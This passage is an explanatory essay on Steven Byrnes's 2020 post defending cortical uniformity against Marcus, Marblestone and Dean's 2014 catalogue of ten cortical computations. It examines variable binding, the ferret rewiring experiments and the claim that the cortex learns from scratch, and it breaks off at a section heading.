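# Steven Byrnes's "Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity" and the dispute over innate brain structure

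## The 2020 post, the paper it answers and what is in dispute

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who was teaching himself neuroscience at the time, posted the short essay *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* on 28 June 2020 to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion concerns artificial intelligence. The essay defends cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the neocortex runs more or less the same algorithm. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and it takes part in perception, language, planning and movement. Byrnes was answering a two-page article that the psychologist Gary Marcus, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the computer scientist Thomas Dean had published in *Science* in October 2014. A longer FAQ accompanied the article and included a table of ten computations that the neocortex might perform by different means.

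The essay drew little attention. It has 18 points and no comments on the forum, while two earlier posts on the same question have 62 and 81 points on LessWrong's *Neocortex* index page. Much later, Byrnes added a warning at the top saying that he had written the piece early in his self-education, that it had "a number of mistakes and confusions", and that he was leaving it up only for historical interest. He did not list the mistakes, so readers have to test each argument separately.

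Earlier posts on the forum had discussed the same question. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) contrasted "evolved modularity", the view that most of the mind's machinery is innate, with a "universal learner". Byrnes's *Human instincts, symbol grounding, and the blank-slate neocortex* (2019) mostly supported uniformity. Alex Zhu's *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020) treated the question as one of the variables in his forecasts of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything people can. For his 2019 post, Byrnes had read one book chapter on each side and asked readers for more. The *Science* article was the next case against uniformity that he came across.

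### One sheet, many functions

Almost all of the neocortex has six layers of cells, parallel to the surface. Anatomists took half a century to agree on that number. Plebe (2018), in *The search of "canonical" explanations for the cerebral cortex*, recounts that Theodor Meynert usually found five and Santiago Ramón y Cajal leaned towards four, before Korbinian Brodmann and others settled on six in the early 1900s. The layers vary within this basic plan. The fourth, which receives most of the input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, is prominent in sensory areas and much less so in motor areas. In the 1970s Rockel and colleagues counted neurons through the full depth of a patch 30 micrometres across. They found about the same number, roughly 110, in most major areas of several species, but about 270 in primary visual cortex. Other researchers later reported that density varied twofold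 or threefold, and a recount in 2013 again found constant numbers.

The same cortical sheet handles sight, touch, grammar and planning. According to Plebe, theories of a "canonical" cortical circuit have to explain how such a uniform structure can perform such varied functions.

The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle gave the best-known answer. In 1957 he found vertical cylinders of neurons, or columns, in the part of the cortex that handles touch. Each was no more than half a millimetre wide and responded to stimulation at one site on the skin. By 1978 he was suggesting that the whole neocortex works on one principle, with the column as its unit of computation. Otto Creutzfeldt had argued much the same a year earlier, in an essay that Marcus reproduces in part in his lecture slides *The atoms of neural computation*. Creutzfeldt argued that "the morphologic differences between cortical areas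 are accidental", and that an area's function depends on where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. In the 2000s the technologist Jeff Hawkins brought the idea to a wider public. Byrnes follows Hawkins in speaking of a common cortical algorithm, the single learning and inference procedure that the whole neocortex uses if cortical uniformity is right.

In an April 2014 talk, *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, Marcus called cortical uniformity "not a crazy view" and gave at least five reasons to take it seriously. The cortex looks surprisingly similar from area to area. A single mathematical model can sometimes produce different behaviour after small changes to its settings. Auditory cortex can come to process input from the eyes if that input reaches it early in life. Layered pattern-recognition networks had done well with more than one kind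 of sensory input. Finally, a theory with one circuit is simpler than a theory with many.

Marcus and other nativists, who think much of the mind's structure is in place before experience, doubt that the neocortex is uniform because of what they infer about the brain from the mind. Steven Pinker, in *The Blank Slate* (2002), argues that the brain's complexity cannot come from the environment alone, because animals that build dams, animals that migrate by the stars and animals that write sonnets can all live in the same environment. This is a good argument against a brain with no inborn structure, but a weaker one against a uniform neocortex, since the inborn goals could be in other parts of the brain, roughly where Byrnes had placed them in 2019.

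Marcus's more specific complaint comes from his work on language. He had trained 1990s neural networks to copy a binary number from input to output. A network trained only on even numbers failed to copy odd ones, because it had never seen a 1 in the last place. Seven-month-old infants did better on a comparable problem. After hearing strings such as "la ta ta" and "ga na na", they could tell "wo fe fe", which follows the pattern, from "wo fe wo", which does not. Marcus concluded that some thinking resembles algebra, with operations that apply to any value of a variable, and that a hierarchy of pattern detectors cannot produce it. He added that nobody had identified the canonical circuit after forty years, that neurons come in hundreds of types, and that a circuit shared with rats does not explain why only humans talk. He granted that the long failure to find the circuit was no "knock-down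 argument", and that the variety of cells was compatible with one very complicated circuit.

### What the 2014 authors proposed

In 2014, Marcus and his co-authors tried to reconcile the variety of cognition with a cortex that looks much the same throughout. They did not propose a theory of inborn modules, each a sealed circuit built for one mental skill, although one might expect that from a nativist and Byrnes's post is easily mistaken for a reply to such a theory. Marcus told his audience that as a graduate student he had expected Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe involved in language, to contain a custom-designed circuit, and that this "just doesn't seem to turn out to be the case."

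In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean mostly ask whether the search for a single canonical circuit is "misguided". They give their alternative in a companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), where they suggest that the cortex might consist of varied building blocks that carry out "elementary, reusable computations". One block keeps an item in working memory, another routes a signal from one area to another, and another rescales a signal relative to its neighbours. A fourth performs variable binding, which ties a placeholder such as "subject of the sentence" to a particular filler such as "dog". Each block does less than a whole skill; language, as Marcus describes it, would be a configuration of many of them. Their table of ten computations marks some as common to many cortical areas, so those blocks could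 not be single-purpose modules. Areas would differ in which blocks they contain. Sensory cortex might be rich in circuits for recognising patterns, prefrontal cortex in circuits for binding, gating and memory storage, and motor cortex in circuits for sequences and changes of coordinates.

Marcus and colleagues suggest that cortical tissue that looks alike could still compute differently. The shapes of the cells and their positions in the layers may be nearly the same everywhere, while genes and experience together determine the "last mile" of wiring, the individual synapses. In their example, a cell in the fifth layer with one molecular tag grows or prunes a synapse depending on whether a potential partner carries a matching molecule. A cell of the same shape with a different tag adjusts its synapses by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.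 An anatomist who looked only at cell shapes would miss the difference. Marcus compares this arrangement to a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of identical-looking blocks that an engineer can set individually to add, compare or filter a signal.

The nativist element in the proposal concerns operations. Marcus wanted more weight on molecular cues than most computational neuroscientists gave them, but he said in the same talk that experience obviously calibrates the brain all the time. He and his colleagues call their table a preliminary "guess" and commit themselves only to cataloguing such operations, a project they liken at the end of the FAQ to listing the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Their proposal is therefore hard to refute row by row, since explaining away one entry only corrects a guess. Byrnes set out to explain away all ten with one mechanism, which would remove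 much of the reason for making a catalogue.

### What Byrnes defended

Byrnes holds that cortical tissue is all-purpose and that its connections determine what it does. In this model, an area that receives signals from the eyes handles sight, and an area wired to the motor pathways controls movement. He contrasts this with a brain that has separate algorithms for vision, language and motor control. He calls his model simplified but true to a first approximation, and adds two caveats that he thinks are almost certainly true.

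One concerns hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, that are fixed from outside rather than learned from the data. Byrnes accepts that these differ by region. For example, the density of particular neuron types varies, and he had noted in 2019 that low-level sensory areas more or less stop learning early in life while high-level conceptual areas never fully do. He therefore predicts that visual cortex with motor nerves coming out of it could control movement, though not quite as well as motor cortex does.

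The other is an innate wiring diagram. The genome sets a coarse plan of which brain regions connect to which, and learning then refines the connections. Byrnes admits he knows little about this plan. He leaves open whether it has tens of connections among a few regions or millions among thousands of tiny ones, and whether a brain would work at all if it started from a random plan. He believes the plan does not carry "much of the weight of human intelligence". In his view, if an animal needs concepts that combine three sources of information, the genome only has to bring the three streams to the same patch of cortex, and the algorithm will build the concepts.

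Given these caveats, the two sides are closer than the post's title suggests. In his talk, Marcus laid out a range of views on how prefrontal cortex might relate to sensory cortex. At one end, prefrontal cortex works in exactly the same way and only gets different inputs. A slightly weaker view allows small differences in settings, such as how long neurons keep firing after a stimulus. A still weaker view treats the areas as variations on a theme that differ in kind as well as degree, like a wing and an arm. At the other end, the areas have nothing important in common. Marcus chose the wing and arm view. Byrnes's view, which allows hyperparameters to vary, fits the neighbouring position of small differences in settings.

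They disagree about whether the differences between areas are only settings. If synapses change faster in one area than in another, that is clearly a hyperparameter. If some cells connect by molecular tag while others follow a Hebbian rule, as in the FAQ's illustration, that looks much more like two procedures. Byrnes says that uniformity survives so long as the variations are "akin to hyperparameters", but he gives no test for borderline cases. Some months after writing the 2019 post, he told a commenter that if some part of the neocortex did turn out to run a different sort of computation, he would shrug and stop counting that part as neocortex. That may be a reasonable way to talk about a mechanism he thinks is widespread, but it makes the claim about "every part" of the neocortex difficult to test.

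### Three questions that readers run together

In most of the 2020 post, Byrnes addresses whether one algorithm could do everything the neocortex does. This is a question about what is possible, and an engineer might settle it without examining a brain. Byrnes takes the ten computations in turn and argues that a single algorithm could subsume or replace each of them.

Even if one algorithm could do everything the brain does, the brain may not use only one, because evolution may have built a dedicated circuit for a job that a general one could have managed. Marcus gives the example of gene regulation, where biologists have found at least half a dozen levels of control, although a sensible designer would have picked one method and kept to it. Byrnes ends his post with his view of what the brain actually does, judging the uniformity hypothesis "basically right" though not certain. If his answers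 on the ten computations work, they remove an objection to a belief he already held on other grounds, chiefly the tissue's uniform appearance.

The word "algorithm" is also ambiguous. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone, who co-wrote the *Science* article, separates a common computation, where every area processes its data in the same way from moment to moment, from a common learning rule, where every area changes with experience in the same way. An artificial neural network usually has one learning rule throughout, but training can still produce many different computations inside it. Marblestone thought a common learning rule more plausible than a common computation. He thought a third possibility, that areas share only a format for communicating with each other, the most plausible. Marcus had said in his talk that he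 would mostly treat the circuit version and the learning-rule version as one. If one can be true without the other, a single learning rule could produce all ten computations in an adult cortex, although the FAQ's suggestion that learning rules themselves vary by area would still be in dispute.

Whether the cortex has any useful skills before it learns is a separate question from how many algorithms it uses. A genome might in principle load one uniform algorithm with ready-made knowledge of faces, or build several different learning algorithms that all begin with no knowledge. Byrnes later used the term "learning from scratch" for the second kind of system, which has an inborn way of learning but gives no useful output until it has learned. He insists in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that this is no blank slate, because the learning algorithm is itself innate. The 2014 authors thought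 that biology could lay down distinct circuits before experience, but having a circuit is different from having a skill. An infant could be born with the wiring to tie "subject of the sentence" to "dog" and still have to learn what a dog is.

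## Marcus's ten computations and how Byrnes's single algorithm would perform them

Byrnes thought the FAQ's table of ten computations was the most serious criticism in anything Marcus and his 2014 co-authors wrote, and all his answers to it rest on one proposed algorithm. He sketched the algorithm in one paragraph of the post and gave a longer account later in 2020, in *My computational framework for the brain*. Most of it comes from his reading of Jeff Hawkins and of Dileep George, who had worked with Hawkins on a theory of the cortex. He warned that nobody knows all the details, "and certainly not me".

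### How the algorithm would work

The basic unit is a generative model, by which Byrnes means a bundle of predictions. Some predict activity on input lines, which bring signals into the neocortex from the eyes, the stomach and elsewhere. Others predict whether other generative models are on or off. Each prediction has a confidence value. For example, a model might predict that one input line will be active with probability 0.6 and that another model will be active with probability 0.4. Predictions and confidences can both vary with time, or with "other parameters" that he doesn't name. A prediction about an output line, such as a command to a muscle, is self-fulfilling because the prediction and the command are the same signal.

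If two models do not contradict each other, the algorithm can build a third that predicts that both are on. For example, it can build a "purple jar" model from a "purple" model and a "jar" model. It can also put models in order, so that one predicts X and then Y, or stack them in a hierarchy. In Byrnes's example, a model for the printed number "85" predicts an "8" next to a "5", and the "8" model predicts certain contours in the image. Some links are not hierarchical. For instance, "is a bird" predicts "is flying" with medium strength, and "is flying" predicts "is a bird" with medium strength too.

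Many combinations of models could explain the brain's inputs at any moment, so the algorithm has to search among them. It favours models that have predicted their inputs correctly, models that fit what the brain already believes, and models that predict reward. Suppose a thirsty person has two equally plausible models of the next few seconds, one in which she reaches for a glass and one in which she sits still. The algorithm selects the first because it predicts more reward, and her arm moves because that model includes predictions about output lines. The treatment of reward is probably the weakest part of the account. In 2022 Byrnes told readers to assume that every mention of reward in the longer essay is wrong in at least some respect.

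The search relies on something "at least vaguely analogous" to belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of connected variables. Each variable sends its neighbours a message about how likely its possible values are, and the neighbours adjust their own estimates and pass them on. Byrnes gives the example of a smudged letter in the middle of a word. Suppose the word reads "c-t" and the smudge fits "a" and "u" equally well. If the rest of the sentence makes "cat" nine times as likely as "cut", that information is passed down to the letter, the odds for "a" become nine to one, and the reader sees an "a".

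Byrnes neither coded nor tested this algorithm, and he acknowledged how easy it is to go wrong when speculating in that way. The closest thing to a working example was a vision program that George had built using ideas from the neocortex. Byrnes studied it to find out whether vision needs its own processing, and he found much that was specific to vision. He attributed some of this to convenience, because the designers had built in by hand things that the program could have learned. He considered some of it part of the innate wiring diagram, and he suspected that the rest differed from how the brain works. Afterwards, he thought everything fitted "pretty well", though he was still unsure about several details.

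### The ten answers

The table below groups the ten computations by the kind of answer Byrnes gave. He says the algorithm performs the first seven everywhere. He attributes part of the eighth, decision making, to the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help select actions. He sketches answers for the last two and says he has not looked into them deeply.

| Computation | Where the FAQ places it | How one algorithm would do it |
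|---|---|---|
| Rapid perceptual classification | Visual system | Fast, rough pathways prime the likeliest models; slower ones correct them |
| Recognition of complex patterns in space and time | Sensory hierarchies | Message-passing, using meaning and the other senses as well as the image |
| Efficient coding of inputs | Sensory and other systems | Each feedforward connection re-encodes its signal as activity in a small subset of neurons |
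| Routing of information | Many cortical areas | Each active model sends its predictions to the models they concern |
| Gain control | Many cortical areas | Neurons scale their responses to the activity around them, probably throughout the cortex |
| Sequencing of events | Language and motor areas, prefrontal cortex | Any model can include an order in time |
| Representing and transforming variables | Motor and higher areas | Population coding, in which many neurons jointly represent one value |
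| Decision making | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | The basal ganglia boost the pattern that promises most reward; contradictory models suppress each other |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | Active models fade gradually when no longer in use |
| Variable binding | Prefrontal cortex with basal ganglia, other higher areas | Models of words, word classes and word order snap together |

Several of these rows are weak evidence against uniformity. Marcus and colleagues mark routing and gain control as common to many cortical areas, so someone who believes in one canonical circuit could accept both as parts of it. For recognizing complex patterns, they suggest belief propagation and cite work by George and Hawkins, the two people Byrnes relies on most. The dispute in that row is over how far the mechanism extends beyond the senses. The smudged letter gives some reason to think it does,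 since knowledge of words affects what the reader sees.

Byrnes makes a similar argument about sequencing, which the table assigns to language, motor and prefrontal areas. People learn what a splash looks like as easily as what a motionless object looks like, so vision must handle order in time too. He says much less about some of the other computations. He had heard that researchers find the usual form of gain control all over the neocortex, but hadn't looked into it. On routing, he thinks brain areas may need to be synchronised to work together, and that signals travel too slowly to synchronise the whole brain at once. There might therefore be "complicated neural machinery" to synchronise some areas and then others. He calls this an implementation detail, but machinery for deciding which areas can communicate is close to what Marcus and his co-authors meant by routing in 2014.

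Marcus and Byrnes agree more than they differ on decision making, since both involve the basal ganglia in it. In Byrnes's account, the basal ganglia receive signals from across the frontal lobe, memorise which cortical patterns have led to reward, and strengthen the most promising one. This is consistent with cortical uniformity because the hypothesis covers only the neocortex, and the basal ganglia lie outside it.

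Working memory is harder for a single algorithm to explain. Marcus and colleagues propose that networks hold an item by settling into an attractor, a pattern of activity that sustains itself until something displaces it. A trace that merely fades would explain why people forget a telephone number, but not how they keep the number while dropping what they heard just after it, or replace it at once with another. Byrnes allows that "there's more to it than that", and he could add a mechanism for refreshing some models and clearing others. But any addition would look rather like the table's separate entry for working memory.

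### Who bit whom

Byrnes illustrates variable binding with the sentence "You jump". A "you" model strongly predicts that the "noun" model is on, and a "jump" model strongly predicts "verb". Another model predicts a sentence with a noun as its subject, followed by a verb. The algorithm combines these into a larger model, "You jump". He adds that "about a zillion" other models must be involved.

The example is too easy because its sentence has only one noun, which must be the subject. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are a better test. The two roles can be written as subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and the two fillers as dog = (1, 0) and man = (0, 1). Both sentences have the same list of active symbols: subject, object, dog, man and bites. Adding the vectors does not distinguish them either, because the roles sum to (1, 1) and the fillers sum to (1, 1) in both.

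Multiplying each role by its filler does help. The outer product of two vectors is a grid that holds every entry of the first times every entry of the second. The product of subject and dog therefore has a 1 where the subject row meets the dog column, and 0 everywhere else. Each sentence has two such products, and adding them gives these matrices, with the dog column first and the man column second:

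| Row | "Dog bites man" | "Man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| subject | 1  0 | 0  1 |
| object | 0  1 | 1  0 |

The matrices differ, and the subject can be recovered from each. Multiplying the row vector for subject, (1, 0), by the matrix gives the top row, which is dog in one sentence and man in the other. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out this scheme in 1990. Ross Gayler explains in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* that its drawback is size. Binding two vectors of length 500 takes 250,000 numbers, and putting the result inside another role takes 125 million. Later versions compress each product back to the original length, which adds some noise.

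Byrnes's algorithm does better than a plain list because his models can include time. "Dog, then bites, then man" and "man, then bites, then dog" are different sequences, and the algorithm could learn to expect either. But word order is only a clue to who does what to whom. In "the surfer sees the violinist", an example from *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production*, the surfer does the seeing. If the verb becomes passive ("is seen by"), the nouns keep their places but the violinist does the seeing. Byrnes could reply that the algorithm also learns a model for passive sentences, in which the first noun is the one acted on. That seems right, but something must still tie "the one acted on" to "surfer" after the words have gone by, and Byrnes does not say in his post what that is.

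The post can be read in two ways that would fill the gap. In the first, snapping together creates a new unit for each pairing, such as "dog as biter". This works for familiar pairings, but the number of units grows with every role and every word, and the brain would have to make new ones while listening. Gayler stresses that people understand combinations they have never met in the time it takes to hear a sentence. By his informal count, a full linguistic description of "The little star's beside a big star" has about 130 elements and 160 relations. In the second reading, role is one of the unnamed "other parameters" that a prediction can depend on. The algorithm can then tell who bit whom, but only because variable binding was built into it from the start.

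Sentences with two dogs make the difficulty plainer, because a "dog" model that can only be on or off cannot be on twice. The role-filler products can represent "the little dog bites the brown dog", because "little" goes in the subject row and "brown" in the object row. They fail on "a little dog and a brown dog bark", where both dogs are subjects. With dog = (1, 0, 0), little = (0, 1, 0) and brown = (0, 0, 1), the subject row adds up to (2, 1, 1), which is also the sum for a little brown dog and a second dog with no stated properties. To fix this, Gayler gives each individual its own label, computed from its properties, and binds the properties to the label. Byrnes could have "little dog" and "brown dog" active as separate composite models, which would also work if the algorithm can build both on the spot and keep them apart. The same problem appears in Byrnes's vision example, where "85"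 needs one "8" model but "88" needs the same model in two places at once, or two copies of it.

### Ways a brain might do it

Marcus and colleagues list several mechanisms that could do the work, and they do not choose between them. In one, activity in a patch of prefrontal cortex serves as a pointer: it tells the basal ganglia which other patch to open for storing or reading, whatever that patch contains. A second uses vector products like those above, in compressed form, so that the same connections that bind "subject" to "dog" would bind it to "cat". In a third, the neurons for "subject" and "dog" fire in rhythm with each other while those for "object" and "man" fire in a different rhythm. (A sentence with two dogs would then require the "dog" neurons to keep both rhythms.)

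The remaining proposal gives each role its own register, a separate group of neurons for whatever fills it. Marblestone returned to this idea with two colleagues in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), which sets out an old objection by Christoph von der Malsburg. If two registers learn separately, their patterns for "chair" have nothing in common, so what the brain learns about chairs in one register doesn't carry over to the other. One answer is a large network that links the registers during learning, so that their patterns stay matched, and disconnects them when they need to hold different things. Marblestone and his colleagues argue that the brain needs some specialised structures in place before it learns, but they allow that binding might have grown out of simpler kinds of memory, like that of the scrub jay, which remembers hundreds of places and when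 it last visited each one.

There is some evidence for registers. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Frankland and Greene found that one part of the left temporal lobe carried information about who acted in a sentence, and a neighbouring part carried information about who was acted on. Müller, Papadimitriou and colleagues simulated this arrangement in *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* (2020). One population of neurons stored words, and two others, randomly connected to the first, represented the two roles. When "truck" arrived while the agent population was open to input, a Hebbian rule linked a group of neurons there to the "truck" neurons. Simple decoders could then tell "the truck hit the ball" from its reverse, and the network could copy a word from one role to the other.

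This helps Byrnes a little, because the simulation used one kind of excitatory neuron and one form of learning rule throughout, with different settings for different populations, much as his two caveats allow. However, Müller and colleagues opened the agent population themselves when "truck" arrived. Their network can store who did what, but it cannot work that out from the grammar.

Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, attempted more of the task. In every area of their simulation, only the neurons with the strongest input fire at each step, and a connection typically strengthens by 5 per cent when the two neurons it joins fire one after the other. They fed the system short sentences together with matching sights and actions. After about ten sentences per word, it had linked words to meanings and sorted nouns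 from verbs. In a further stage, it learned the language's basic word order well enough to produce new sentences. The researchers supplied the sounds of the words in advance and chose which areas connect. They also gave vision a stronger link to one word area and movement a stronger link to the other. This combination of a uniform rule, a wiring diagram and a few regional settings is close to what Byrnes defends. But the system has nothing like his searching and message-passing, and its grammar does not go beyond basic word order.

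Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm could learn language was Gamalon, a start-up that processed text with generative models that can be combined. He wrote that it worked great, "Or so they say!", and called the evidence weak. A much better demonstration comes from a system he thought far less like the cortex. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on programs of 17 lines. A program might set k to 2, j to k and w to j, among irrelevant lines, and the network had to give the value of w. It had no built-in operation for variable binding. At first it did no better than chance, about 12 per cent. It then reached 56 per cent by favouring numbers from the first lines, and eventually followed the chains correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of new programs.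 Wu and colleagues altered the network's internal activity and showed that it had learned to use part of its workspace as an addressable memory.

### From "could" to "does"

The Transformer result shows that a general learning method can produce variable binding, which Byrnes needed to show but could not in 2020. It does not establish how people bind variables, and neither would a complete, working version of Byrnes's algorithm.

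Byrnes also specified his algorithm too loosely for it to be proved wrong. When one of Marcus's computations required something extra, such as synchronisation between areas or a re-encoding step at every connection, Byrnes added it as another ingredient or set it aside as a detail. When he found vision-specific parts in George's program, he offered three explanations, all consistent with cortical uniformity. He asks whether any aspect of language is beyond "this kind of algorithm", which is the right question, but an algorithm whose parts are undecided can be adjusted to fit almost any answer. To make the claim testable, he would have had to fix the list of ingredients and say that every area of the cortex has all of them.

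In Byrnes's defence, he was answering a challenge, not offering proof. He reports only that the 2014 paper "didn't move me at all", and he doesn't need a demonstration to justify that. If the table is an argument that no single algorithm could do all ten jobs, he can answer it by describing a plausible way for one algorithm to do them. He does this for most of the rows. His account of variable binding is a promising start, but the words "snap together" don't explain the hard step.

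The table doesn't prove that the cortex uses separate mechanisms either, since it is compatible with ten circuits, three, or one. Its rows are divided by function, and Marcus and colleagues often list several possible mechanisms for one function and similar mechanisms for different functions. Attractor networks appear under both working memory and variable binding. Competition between neurons appears under both efficient coding and decision making, and one entry for sequencing is an application of variable binding.

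Language models also illustrate Marblestone's point that one learning rule can produce many computations. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined how nine language models recall which items in a text go together, and found that they combine three mechanisms that nobody had built in separately. One relies on position, and the other two take over where position becomes unreliable. Marcus has a reply to such examples. According to Wu and colleagues, he and others had allowed that a neural network might come to handle rules systematically, but said that it would do so by implementing explicit binding operations. If the cortex learns its binding circuits in that way, Byrnes could be right about the learning algorithm, and the 2014 catalogue would still be worth compiling as a list of what an adult cortex has learned to do.

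## What brain evidence says about uniform cortex and inborn skills

The experiments people cite most often for cortical uniformity come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT, which got ferrets to process sight in the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. One day after a ferret's birth, surgeons cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus and removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eye normally end. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which sent their signals along its usual route to primary auditory cortex. The surgeons did not operate on the cortex itself. At that age, fibres from the thalamus had not yet grown into their final layers, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input almost from the start.

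*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) examined adult ferrets with rewired auditory cortex. In a normal ferret's primary visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle sit together, and around certain points, called pinwheel centres, the preferred angles run through every orientation. The rewired auditory cortex had the same kind of map, and its neurons were tuned as sharply as those in visual cortex. Its internal wiring had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot marked about twelve patches of connected cells in rewired auditory cortex and in visual cortex, but only about four in normal auditory cortex.

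The conversion was incomplete. Pinwheel centres were about a quarter as dense as in visual cortex (1.1 per square millimetre, compared with 4.5), and the groups of similarly tuned neurons were larger and less regularly spaced. The patches of connected cells were smaller than in normal auditory cortex but tended to be larger than in visual cortex.

Sur's group also tested whether the animals could see with this tissue. They trained rewired ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds, then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the new pathway covered. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They could also distinguish stripes of different widths, though less finely than with normal vision. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting the lights but still detected sounds. The neuroscientists Makin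 and Krakauer (2023), who recount this result in *Against cortical reorganisation*, object that an animal can detect a light without any tuning to edges, so the behaviour does not show that the new map was useful. Judging stripe width is harder than detecting a light, but it doesn't require the map either.

Marcus and colleagues' FAQ gives three caveats about the experiments in which auditory cortex processed rerouted visual signals. First, researchers had shown the effect only in primary sensory areas, which might share a pattern-recognition design that frontal cortex lacks. Second, the auditory cortex kept some of its own properties, and the resulting vision had defects. Third, the surgeons had relied on the molecular cues that guide growing fibres. Visual and auditory areas share some of these cues, but they might not work as well for sending visual signals to prefrontal cortex.

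Guidance cues limit which areas an experimenter can route signals to, which leaves open what an area would do with the signals if they arrived. The defects fit Byrnes's 2020 prediction that tissue would do another area's job less well than that area does. The defects would be equally unsurprising if the two areas had related but distinct circuits.

The restriction to sensory areas matters most. Other laboratories have rewired hamsters as well as ferrets, and according to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, surgeons can also steer fibres from the eye to the thalamic relay for touch, but touch is still a sense. In 2014 Marcus and colleagues knew of no published success in routing vision to prefrontal cortex, and they counted this as indirect evidence against uniformity. The evidence is weak, because researchers may not have tried the experiment.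 In 2023 Makin and Krakauer still called the outcome an open question. They also quote the original researchers' conclusion that primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations" whatever the sense. That conclusion describes uniformity across the sensory areas, but Byrnes needs it to hold for the frontal lobe as well.

### Settings or separate designs

Many of the differences that Marcus and colleagues list are between frontal and sensory cortex. The main excitatory cells of prefrontal cortex have on average up to 23 times as many dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory signals, as those in primary visual areas. The mix of interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours, also differs. In primary visual cortex, about 75 per cent of them contain the protein parvalbumin, and in prefrontal cortex the most common kind, at about 45 per cent, contains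 calretinin. The dominant local connections in motor cortex run downwards, from the second layer to the fifth, while sensory areas have prominent upward connections. Neurons in frontal cortex are also more likely to connect back to one another, and some of their synapses briefly strengthen with repeated use, whereas most cortical synapses weaken. This may help frontal activity persist after a stimulus has gone.

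Marcus and colleagues conclude only that such differences make it plausible that areas compute in different ways. Byrnes answers in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that the differences are like hyperparameters, or like giving one algorithm different goals and connections in different places. The six-layered neocortex shades into the older three-layered cortex through intermediate types, and Byrnes thinks this gradation also points to a single algorithm. A learning algorithm could change gradually as its settings change, but a program that sorts lists could not turn by small steps into one that solves logic puzzles and stay useful all the way.

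Gradual variation between cortical areas is some evidence for a common origin and a common plan, but it doesn't rule out different computations. Marcus and colleagues cite a circuit model by Kouh and Poggio that, depending on its settings, roughly picks out its largest input or performs other operations. If changing the settings can change the operation, two areas could lie on one smooth scale and still compute different things.

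A worse problem is that the word "hyperparameter" can be used to cover missing parts. Byrnes told a commenter that he was inclined to count even motor cortex's lack of a clear fourth layer as a difference in settings. Yet in the same essay he suggests that small cells in the fourth layer perform "pattern separation", which mixes incoming signals in many random combinations so that similar inputs activate different cells. An area without those cells lacks a step that other areas have. If a missing part counts as a part whose size is set to zero, then a cortex containing all ten of Marcus's computations as separate circuits, each switched on in some areas and off in others, would also be "one algorithm" with ten settings. Byrnes's reply would then be compatible with the theory it was meant to answer.

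Byrnes offers a better criterion in the same essay. He writes that a future researcher who had a really good understanding of how "Isocortex Area #147" works would be well on the way to understanding every other part of the cortex ("isocortex" is another name for neocortex). A cortex with ten circuits, switched on or off in different areas, would fail this test, because a researcher who had mastered one area would know only the circuits switched on there. The uniformity claim can therefore be proved wrong if we judge it by this criterion rather than by whether the differences between areas can be called "hyperparameters." One way to test it would be to build a working model of visual cortex and try to turn it into a model of prefrontal cortex by changing only its settings and connections. Having to add new parts would count against Byrnes.

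The criterion still needs a comparison, because knowing how neurons work in one part of the brain helps a little in understanding every other part. Understanding visual cortex should help much more with prefrontal cortex than with, say, the hypothalamus. Byrnes also doesn't say how far along "well on the way" is. No one can run the test now, because nobody yet understands any area well enough.

### Learning from scratch

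Byrnes later put more weight on the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance. He writes that this would hold even if 50,000 parts of the cortex used 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms, though he doubts that they do. The evidence about spines and interneurons therefore doesn't count against learning from scratch.

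Cortical uniformity does suggest that learning shapes the cortex. If every area has the same algorithm but adult areas do very different jobs, something must have made them different after the start, and learning is the obvious candidate. Byrnes says he cannot see how uniformity would work without learning.

In the January 2026 revision of *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes claims that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. The cortex, in which he includes older parts such as the hippocampus, and the striatum, a large structure beneath it, make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum about 10. His figure was 96 per cent until 2024, when he stopped counting the thalamus and a region called the pallidum. He contrasts the learning regions with what he calls the steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which works from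 birth and has to supply any useful behaviour that an animal has not learned. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

Byrnes argues that the genome could hardly specify the connections of every granule cell in the cerebellum. These tiny neurons are thought to do pattern separation, and an adult human has about 50 billion of them, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. The corresponding cells are wired differently even in genetically identical fruit flies. If the wiring is random at small scale, whatever receives its output must learn what that output means. This argument is persuasive for the cerebellum but less so for the cortex. A commenter on the essay pointed out that neighbouring cells in the cortex's fourth layer tend to carry similar signals, so even random local connections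 would leave some order, which evolution could build on.

### Newborns and unopened eyes

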